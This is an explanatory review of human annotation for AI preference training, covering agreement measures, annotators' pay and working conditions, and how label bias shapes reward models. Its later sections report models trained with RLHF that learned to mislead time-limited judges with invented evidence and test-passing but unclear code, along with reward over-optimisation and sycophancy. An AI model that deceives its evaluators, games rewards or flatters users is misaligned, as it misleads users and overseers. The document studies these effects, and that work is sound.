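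One interviewee's team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. When lawyers and witnesses interrupted each other, the researchers couldn't agree whether an exchange contained one reference or three. They decided to label longer stretches of text, which would raise agreement, and counted the whole exchange once. But the new labels no longer recorded repetition, and a claim probably influences a jury more if jurors hear it repeatedly.

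### Three premises

People who treat agreement as a sign of good labels usually rely on three premises, often without stating them:

1. Annotators judge each item independently.
2. They judge the quality that the developer wants to measure.
3. Each item has one right answer, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake.

If these assumptions hold, and annotators are right more often than wrong, high agreement is good evidence that the labels are right. But the agreement rate can't show whether annotators are usually right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent annotators who are each wrong 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, the same rate as two who are each right 90% of the time.

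### Independent judgement

Suppose 100 annotators answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 55% chance of being right, and 60 answer yes. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are now

(0.55 / 0.45)^(60 − 40) ≈ 55 to 1

or a probability of about 98%. Now suppose that only five people judged for themselves and split three to two, while everyone else copied one of the five. The count could still be 60 to 40, but the odds would be only 0.55 / 0.45, or a probability of 55%.

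Crowd workers who can't see each other's answers come closest to satisfying the first premise. Annotators who share a chat room satisfy it less well, and those who agree on labels in consensus meetings don't satisfy it at all. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that pay undermines it too. They reviewed 346 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that consensus is "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". In their account, clients reject work that differs from their own view, so workers suppress what they think and guess what the client wants. A majority vote then removes much of the remaining dissent.

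The Venezuelan annotator who expected his client to mark him wrong about an anti-Latino post fits this description. But the review can't show how common such cases are or how far agreement would fall if clients stopped penalising dissent. It covers annotation in general, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of conferences may favour Western, English-language research. Penalties can also improve labels, because a worker who loses pay for missing a false statement has a reason to check the facts.

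### The intended quality

Annotators may also agree because they are all judging something easier than the developer intended. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone, crowd workers found factual errors in only 2.2% of assertive answers, about a tenth as many as the researchers did. Two workers who each flag 2.2% of the answers must agree on at least 95.6% of them, even if they never flag the same one and both miss most of the errors.

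Some annotators answer a different question from the one they were asked. When Arzberger and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a skincare advertisement was fair, one wrote that a line promising flawless skin made her feel good because she was unhappy with her own. Another objected that the same line told her she wasn't pretty enough. Experts can also fail to separate criteria. The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues scored the severity and the likelihood of harm separately, but the two scores correlated at 0.91. They may have relied on one overall impression of risk, although the more severe harms may also have been the more likely ones in these replies.

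Narrower questions can help annotators agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged 64 chatbot replies to simulated users with psychosis, using seven yes-or-no criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, and reached a kappa of 0.80. Jafari's psychiatrists, using five-point scales, had disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The two studies aren't directly comparable. Reese and colleagues had also tested their criteria and rewritten those that produced poor agreement, which probably raised their kappa.

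The high kappa doesn't show that the criteria are right. One of them counts against any reply that challenges or questions a delusion, on the grounds that this is unlikely to help and may make the user look for reasons to believe it. Whether that clinical view is right depends on evidence about patients. If it were wrong, the two raters would have agreed just as often, and their labels would have penalised good replies.

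Harvey and colleagues describe several ways to test validity. One is to check whether labels contain information they shouldn't. In some language-understanding datasets, researchers could tell which annotator wrote the questions from the questions themselves, so the datasets partly measure the writers' habits. Another is to check whether labels predict something they should, but that requires choosing the right outcome. In one project, annotators labelled people's emotions at particular moments in a video, but the practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could predict if someone was generally sad.

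For preference labels, a developer could check whether answers that annotators called helpful did help users finish their tasks. This check is easier for a spreadsheet formula than for mental health advice. One of Jafari's psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

### Five sources of bad labels

The third premise, that disagreement means someone made a mistake, holds for arithmetic and for rules such as "reject any answer over 300 words". For other tasks, Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of problems. The examples below are invented.

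| Source | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | Passing a 400-word answer despite a 300-word limit | Give feedback, retrain or remove the annotator |
| Ambiguity: the instructions say too little | "Concise" could mean few words or few points | Rewrite the instructions |
| Impossibility: the item contains too little information | Nobody knows whether a user asking about ibuprofen has kidney disease | Add context or drop the item |
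| Subjectivity: the label depends on values or beliefs | Whether a joke about religion is offensive | Specify in the instructions which view to apply |
| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator supplied the label | A chatbot chose the answer in a survey of human preferences | Remove labels from outside the intended group |

The wrong fix can raise agreement without improving the labels. Retraining can teach annotators to make the same guess about whether the user has kidney disease, without giving them any way to find out. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority about what "concise" means leaves a team that happens to share one reading. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay would be unfair and useless if the instructions caused the disagreement.

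To find the source, they suggest letting annotators mark items as impossible to label and having them label some items twice. An annotator with a firm opinion should give the same label both times, while one guessing at an unclear instruction may not, unless they have settled on one reading of it.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they applied to each item. Reviewers could then see whether two people had applied different rules or read the same one differently. They could also spot cases where people reached the same label for different reasons.

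Specifying a view to deal with subjectivity is the most debatable of the fixes. It makes sense for a developer who wants all annotators to apply that view, but it would ruin a project meant to find out what people find offensive.

### One view or many

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should choose between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines before collecting labels. Prescriptive guidelines tell annotators to apply one view, so disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need rewriting. Descriptive guidelines ask for annotators' own views, so disagreement may be a finding, and the agreement rate measures at best how subjective the task is.

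The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made annotators agree, but that doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech well. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking annotators for their opinions. A developer who defines "harmful" in one sentence may therefore believe that annotators are applying company policy when they are mostly using their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues warn that a dataset labeled this way neither reflects one view consistently nor records a range of views that anyone could interpret.

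### The case for a uniform policy

Munir and colleagues want developers to treat disagreement as information about people's different experiences. They cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members marked more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. A majority vote among students would have hidden this difference.

A developer with a legitimate policy has a strong case for requiring annotators to follow it. Social media companies moderate posts under detailed rules, and if annotators follow their own opinions instead, the treatment of a post may depend on who labelled similar ones. An annotator who dislikes a rule can argue against it, but a client who pays them to apply it does no wrong by rejecting labels that ignore it. Röttger and colleagues add that a written policy lets outsiders see and challenge the view behind the labels.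 Coyne argues that if annotators only extend the developer's judgement, the developer remains fully responsible for the result.

Not every dissenting label reflects a valuable perspective. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved errors. In one example, a user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and a response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that response probably missed the mistake.

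Annotators may also reject their first answer. One of Arzberger's participants rated a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude people who spoke English fluently as a second language. Keeping only her first label would have misrepresented her considered view.

Surveying opinion properly is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cite a study that used 641 people to label 15 examples. Disagreement among four contractors is therefore a poor measure of public opinion.

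Some of Munir's evidence depends on there being right answers. The review reports that volunteers with direct experience of a subject were 1.9 times as accurate as paid crowd workers on specialised tasks. Measuring accuracy requires a standard, so this result gives more support to the claim that a majority can be wrong than to the claim that no annotator is wrong.

The developer's reply works only where the policy settles the case. Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps in which annotators must use their own judgement. If a reviewer penalises dissent in those gaps, the project enforces the reviewer's guess, and Munir's criticism applies. Even where the policy is clear to the people who wrote it, disagreement can show that annotators find it unclear. A developer who wants uniform labels therefore still has reason to keep the original votes, since even labels that are errors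 under the policy can help the developer rewrite it.

### Four readings of one vote

What makes a label right depends on the annotator's role. In Coyne's extension model, a right label is the one the developer would have chosen. In the evidence model, a right label matches a fact or what a community believes. In the authority model, a representative group is entitled to decide, and its decision doesn't have to match any earlier answer.

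Suppose a user says that life feels hopeless, and a chatbot replies with sympathy and suggests professional help but doesn't mention that it is an AI. Two of Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed about whether such a reply must include that reminder. The more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. The average score for those 163 replies is 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

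Now imagine that 100 annotators judge the reply, and 60 find it acceptable.

| Model | What the split means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some annotators misjudged the policy, or it has a gap | Decide whether the policy requires a reminder, and label the reply accordingly |
| Evidence about a fact | Most annotators think the reply is safe without a reminder | Consider their expertise and independence, and look for better evidence |
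| Evidence about opinion | About 60% of the community may accept the reply | Check that the annotators are representative, and record the percentage |
| Authority | The group has accepted the reply, if it decides by majority | Follow the decision, even if the developer disagrees |

Under the extension model, the developer can overrule all 60 annotators who chose "acceptable". If the vote is evidence about a fact, a trial comparing users who see a reminder with users who don't could outweigh it. If the vote is a survey of opinion, a random sample of this size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and reporting only "acceptable" would hide the 40% who disagree.

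Under the authority model, the 40 were outvoted but not mistaken. Coyne treats majority rule only as a starting point, because fairness may require giving some groups more weight. People who have been through a similar crisis might be one such group. Annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its own answers can't claim that the public decided.

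Coyne recommends dividing such questions into parts and choosing a model for each. Whether a reminder prevents harm is a factual question, while its tone is mostly for the developer to choose. The public may need to decide whether a chatbot should ever counsel someone without identifying itself. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that this instruction leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views, and suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

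## How pay, deadlines and supervision affect judgements

An annotator may know whose view to apply and still have too little time, knowledge or incentive to apply it well. Workers have described such conditions in detail. It is harder to show that a condition changed their labels, because that requires comparing labels made with and without it, and companies rarely publish the data.

### A survey of US data workers

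Much of the testimony comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, 2025) produced with the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, 160 US data workers completed a survey, and 15 of them also gave interviews. They worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, in jobs that included rating chatbots and search results and moderating content.

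The union organises these workers, and the report argues for stronger labour rights. The questions were tested on union members, and respondents were found through social media and worker networks. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages describe these 160 people, not the whole workforce.

According to the report, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they are not adequately trained. This happens several times a day to 20%, several times a week to 26%, and at least once a month to 37%. The 87% seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". If "regularly" means several times a week or more, the figure is 46%.

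### Time per task

A short deadline should make annotators rely more on an answer's tone, which they can judge faster than its facts. One rater at GlobalLogic, the contractor that rates Gemini's answers for Google, told Bansal that her timer fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 after six months. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If a task has two such responses, reading them takes about four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes for fact-checking and rating instead of 26. She began to doubt the quality of her work.

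Supervisors can also change how much annotators care about accuracy. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another GlobalLogic rater, said her managers first told her to put quality before quantity. They soon complained that she was slow, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A third said that every week they skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Deadlines can therefore affect which items annotators label as well as how carefully they label them.

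Research on other kinds of annotation gives some support to these accounts. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, cites studies in which strict limits on viewing time lowered performance and long sessions without breaks made labels more variable. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), crowd workers who spent longer labelling videos found slightly more of what was in them (a correlation of 0.23), but their positive labels were hardly more likely to be right (0.04). Those workers set their own pace, and some fast workers may have been skilled, so the correlations don't show how a shorter time limit would affect accuracy.

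### Persuasive answers under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people with limited time judge a model's output before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. The model argued for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

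The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. RLHF made people approve the models' outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
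|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up less accurate than chance. They had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs. People on the question task also earned twice as much for correct judgements as for wrong ones. After RLHF, the models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to try.

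Wen and colleagues gave people the same time limits before and after RLHF, so their experiment shows that training can make errors harder for hurried people to catch. It is often cited as evidence about time pressure, but it does not show how many errors people would have caught with an hour. The effect also did not depend on hurried feedback in training. Chatbot Arena's users may spend only a minute or so on a comparison, but the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward was calculated automatically from the two easiest tests for each problem. Models rewarded for actual correctness instead misled people far less often.

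### Piece rates and capped pay

Piece rates reward speed, and a cap on paid time penalises anyone who exceeds it. A Telus worker told the union's researchers that he had five paid minutes to check a video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours. At $14 an hour, a worker who spends ten minutes on a task with five paid minutes effectively earns $7 an hour.

A former Outlier worker described harsher rules. On some projects, workers got nothing for a task that expired after an hour. On another, they had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A worker with five minutes left has a strong reason to count a borderline reply as misbehaviour. The former worker did not say anyone did this, but the incentive would push every worker's labels in the same direction.

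The classic experiments on pay concern simpler work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts had Mechanical Turk workers sort traffic photographs and solve word puzzles at different pay rates. Higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but did not make them more accurate. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, which may explain why the extra money did not make them try harder.

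How clients describe pay can also matter, at least on hard items. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), crowd workers labelled the emotions in tweets under differently worded incentives. The wording had no significant effect on easy tweets but significantly affected how much workers agreed about difficult ones. The researchers derived the "correct" labels from the workers' own answers, so the experiment can't show which wording produced more accurate labels.

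*Counting on Consensus* concludes that bonuses for accuracy can help, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. A bonus is unlikely to improve people's work if they don't know how to earn it, and only 14% of the union's respondents said the criteria for staying in good standing were completely clear.

### Insecure work

Workers mostly say that fear of losing work makes annotators put the speed target above everything else and keep quiet about bad instructions, rather than making them more careful. One contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects called the time target "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs, because nobody knew how their speed compared with everyone else's. Another recalled a manager warning the team to work faster or lose their jobs, since the company had not yet secured the project.

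In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that some workers in one round of layoffs heard that their project was winding down, while others believed they were laid off for complaining about pay and conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes vendors cutting wages to the minimum. Bianet calls even expert work at $150 an hour precarious.

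None of these sources compares the labels of secure and insecure workers. Insecurity may also affect labels through turnover. Respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year, so many would leave before a team could learn much from their experience.

### Thin training and unfamiliar subjects

Annotators with little training have to guess more often. Of the union's respondents, 36% called their training ineffective and only 15% called it highly effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw. For answers the documents do not cover, "accuracy" can only mean agreement with a reviewer or an answer key.

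Training can't give raters specialist expertise, and Google's rules once allowed for this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes an old instruction telling GlobalLogic's raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" such as coding or maths. Under the rule of December 2024, they had to rate the parts they understood instead. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better.

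Google replied that raters also judge style and format. A spokesperson added that the rule would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

That is reasonable if Google keeps ratings of format separate from ratings of accuracy and takes the notes into account. But people find it hard to judge criteria separately. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, workers marked irrelevant answers down for factual errors that weren't there. Raters might similarly give an answer credit for physics they can't follow because its layout is clear. One GlobalLogic rater's account also doesn't fit Google's description. He told Bansal that he had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and maths, of which he had "no knowledge". Jackson-Artis had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, and pictured a newly diagnosed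 patient reading them.

Nobody has published a comparison of ratings from before and after the change.

### Not knowing what the work is for

Keeping a model's purpose secret from annotators can affect their judgements. They have less to go on when the guidelines don't cover a case, since a good answer for a children's tutor may be a poor one for a lawyer. They may also care less about the work if it seems pointless. One GlobalLogic rater said she had no idea where her ratings went or what they were for.

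*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) used a field experiment on Mechanical Turk to test how what workers are told about a task affects their motivation. All the workers marked cells in images. The researchers told one group that they were labelling tumour cells to help medical research, told a second group nothing about the purpose, and told a third that their work would be thrown away. Compared with the second group, the first did more work of about the same quality, and the third did as much work but of lower quality.

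Secrecy alone may therefore do little harm to quality, as long as annotators believe that someone uses their labels. But annotators in the experiment marked cells in images, which they can do correctly without knowing what the images are for. The experiment can't settle whether secrecy harms choices between two answers, which often depend on knowing the purpose.

### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who is short of time or knowledge can ask a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne looked for signs of this among 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarising medical abstracts, as described in *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 survey led by Zhang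 (not the Zhang who studied diverging preferences), in which 34% of participants on the crowd platform Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen such signs, and they may have run more studies or become better at spotting AI use. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work.

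These figures all concern written text. A preference label is only a choice of A or B, so it has no writing style that could reveal the use of a model, and nobody seems to know how often annotators let a model choose. If many annotators consulted the same chatbot, they would agree more often, and label quality would appear to improve in projects that measure it by agreement.

Companies also differ on whether using a chatbot for rating work is misconduct. Contractors on OpenAI projects can lose their jobs for it. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to "just ask Gemini" when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. A rater who checks Gemini's answer by asking Gemini will probably miss any mistake that the model makes both times.

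### Choosing at random, or choosing the worst

One contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they either ignored the responses and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one, hoping to sabotage the training. In the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. This single anonymous account can't show how common sabotage is.

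*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) is a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers, citing inattention and poor quality. They still had to pay everyone, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Work by local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples.

Catching careless annotators is harder in preference work, because an unusual choice may be sincere. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who judges carefully some of the time and otherwise picks at random. The chance that this annotator gives the expected answer to a gold item is

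P(match) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

Here θ is the share of items the annotator judges carefully, and p is the share of careful people who would give the expected answer. If p is 99%, a fully careful annotator matches the expected answer 99% of the time, and one who answers at random matches it 50% of the time. If p is 55%, the careful annotator matches only 55% of the time, and it would take hundreds of gold items to tell the two apart. Gold items should therefore have answers that almost every careful person would choose, and should look like ordinary items so that annotators can't recognise them and be careful only on those.

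Liu and colleagues propose a base wage plus a bonus for passing such a test. In experiments on Prolific, gold items chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, in which annotators must select a specified answer. Someone who always picks the worst response would fail even faster than someone who picks at random. But items with obvious answers can test only whether annotators are paying attention, and are of little use for measuring how well they judge close calls.

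### Distressing content and the stress hypothesis

Some annotators spend their days reading about suicide, abuse and violence. Rachael Sawyer told Bansal that her work at GlobalLogic eventually became nothing but moderating extreme content, which nobody had warned her about. She said that doing dozens of tasks a day, at ten minutes each, led to anxiety and panic attacks. In the union survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support. Most could opt out of sensitive content or move to another project, but one Telus worker feared having no tasks left after doing so.

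Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this kind of strain changes which answers annotators prefer. Distressed people, they suggest, may favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user without reservation and delay any practical advice. The strain could come from upsetting prompts in the preference work itself, or carry over from safety labelling that the same people do at other times. The hypothesis makes five predictions:

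1. The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditionally validating replies.
2. Models trained on their labels show this style mostly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
3. Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On prompts about distress, affected models give more validation relative to redirection, meaning steps towards advice or other help.
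5. When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, as with some mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards support.

Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Outsiders can test the style of finished models, but as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, a company might have made its chatbot comforting on purpose. A researcher with access to those records would still have to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the tasks. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and no one has yet shown that this strain alters preference labels.

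### Measured effects and testimony

The evidence is strongest for simple crowd tasks and weakest for the conditions that preference annotators complain about most.

| Condition | What researchers have measured | What rests on testimony or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines | Worse performance under strict viewing limits in other annotation work | Shorter timers made ratings of Gemini less accurate |
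| Pay | More output but no better quality on simple tasks | Capped pay makes preference annotators careless |
| Insecurity | No direct measurement of labels | Fear of dismissal makes annotators put speed first |
| Missing expertise | No published before-and-after comparison for the no-skip rule | Generalists misjudge specialist answers |
| Secrecy | Worse work from people who expected it to be thrown away | Annotators choose differently when they don't know a model's purpose |
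| AI use | Estimates for written answers | Annotators let chatbots choose between responses |
| Distress | No direct measurement of preference labels | Strain makes annotators favour validating replies |

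## What a model learns from inconsistent or conforming labels

How much a hurried or conforming annotator affects the finished model depends largely on whether other annotators make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes do not cancel out over many labels as random ones mostly do.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose reply A is better than reply B by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, so careful annotators prefer A 73% of the time. Now suppose that annotators slip on 20% of the labels and record the opposite of what they meant. The share of labels that favour A becomes

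0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64

A reward model that fits this share exactly learns a score gap of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.57. The gap has shrunk by almost half, but A still scores higher, as it would at any slip rate below 50%.

Suppose instead that 60% of annotators follow a norm that always favours B, perhaps because B includes a warning, and the other 40% judge carefully and favour A 73% of the time. Only 29% of the labels now favour A (0.4 × 0.73), and the learned gap is −0.88, so the model scores B above A. The margin of error on that 29% is about nine percentage points with 100 labels and less than one with 10,000, so buying more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. The order reverses once about 32% of annotators follow the norm.

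Most norms favour the better reply in some pairs and the worse one in others. If the norm is to pick the longer reply, the better reply wins 29% of the time when it is shorter and 89% when it is longer (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.73). A reward model can fit both figures by giving a reply 0.62 points for being better and 1.50 for being longer. The reward model has still learned something true about quality, but a language model trained on its scores gains more from lengthening its answers than from improving them.

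### How many independent raters there are

When annotators' errors are correlated, several labels are worth fewer than they seem. If n raters judge an item and r is the correlation between their errors, then

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent ones. Adding more raters with the same correlation r can't raise that number above 1/r, or about 3.3.

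Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the formula to a workforce of 1,000 annotators, divided into clusters of 200 who share a vendor and working conditions. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each cluster, the 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

Correlation between labels makes their average less precise, but it does not determine the size of a shared bias. If stress or another factor raises the preference for one kind of reply by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, the overall average shifts by three points whether the correlation r is 0 or 0.2. Labels from a thousand independent annotators can therefore still contain a shared bias.

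### How much random noise a model tolerates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested the effect of random label errors on summarisation and dialogue tasks. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, corrupted a chosen share of its labels, and trained a small language model on the resulting labels. They then measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those from the same model before preference training.

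Raising the share of wrong labels by ten points lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the share was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and became harmful only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

This is good evidence that a developer can tolerate many careless annotators, at least if they are careless in different ways. The researchers tried random flips, errors concentrated on close calls, and random errors in the scores behind the labels, and all three did similar harm at the same error rate. None of these pushed labels towards a particular feature, such as length, so the result can't show that a model would tolerate a norm that 40% of annotators follow.

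### Split votes and unanimous votes

When annotators split over two replies, a reward model should learn that the replies are about equally good. To test this, Zhang and colleagues, who also sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained reward models on each dataset and recorded the probability each model gave to the reply it rated higher in new pairs.

With majority labels from MultiPref, that probability averaged 79% on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and 80% on pairs where annotators clearly disagreed. Training on every individual vote instead lowered the figures to 67% and 66%, so the reward model became less confident overall but no better at telling contested pairs from settled ones. With majority labels from HelpSteer2, the model separated the two groups slightly better, at 75% and 72%.

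A likely reason is that new pairs have no votes, so the reward model would have to identify divisive pairs from their text alone. Zhang and colleagues made some progress by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. This raised its score for identifying divisive pairs by 0.16, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

When 60% of annotators follow a norm, a majority vote removes the dissenting labels before training starts. Even a model trained on all the votes may not reflect the dissent.

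### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Training can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the answers. Suppose a reward model gives replies in a certain style an advantage of d points, and the developer applies a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model. If the replies are otherwise equal and training works perfectly, then

odds of the style after training = odds before × exp(d / λ)

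If annotators prefer the style 53% of the time, d is about 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, a model that used the style in half its answers would end up using it in 77% of them. A weaker penalty would raise the share further.

In an experiment in *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to pairs of answers, using first names that signal gender and race, and had 60 simulated annotators vote on them. On average, a woman's name swayed these annotators about as much as a one-point advantage in quality. The researchers then trained two language models on the votes with direct preference optimization (DPO). Before training, the models chose women's and men's names about equally often. Afterwards, they gave women's names a probability of 96% to 97%.

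Training doesn't always amplify annotators' preferences, though. The researchers also trained models on votes from the 227 real annotators behind MultiPref, who favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally. The smaller model's answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens on average, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. But the share of answers with Markdown rose by no more than chance could explain, so a preference in the labels is not enough to predict how the model will behave.

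### When training exploits the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from the answers that annotators happened to compare. Training then searches for answers that score highly, and a disproportionate number of these are answers the reward model overrates. At first, higher scores still go with better answers. Eventually most of the gain in score comes from the reward model's errors, and quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. In the example of the longer reply, a model might first add a useful explanation and later add padding.

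The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, so that the researchers could track true quality. As training moved the language model further from its starting version, the gold-standard score first rose and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. They found that the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

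√(the smaller of K and log M)

K measures how far training may move the model from its starting version, and M is the number of comparisons. If K exceeds log M, the developer is optimising harder than the data can support. When the amount of data is the limit, even increasing it from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It fitted closely, and it still held when they added independent random noise to the labels. But the same reward model also defined true quality, so adding labels brought the learned reward closer to true quality. If annotators shared a norm, adding their labels would bring the learned reward closer to that norm instead.

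*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix the problem. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Training can exploit errors that annotators didn't cause. Yan and colleagues built a toy example with eight prompts, eight responses and an annotator who always chose correctly. The reward model was still far from the ideal one, partly because the comparisons didn't cover enough of the possible answers. Bad behavior in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that annotators had a bad norm.

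### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the trait researchers have most often linked to preference labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which response annotators preferred. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

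The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* narrows the claim further. An AI grader scored how strongly each response validated the user and separately judged whether the user's claim was sound. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often annotators preferred the more validating response than the less validating one. Community Alignment contains choices from annotators in five countries, collected to study differences in values.

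| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
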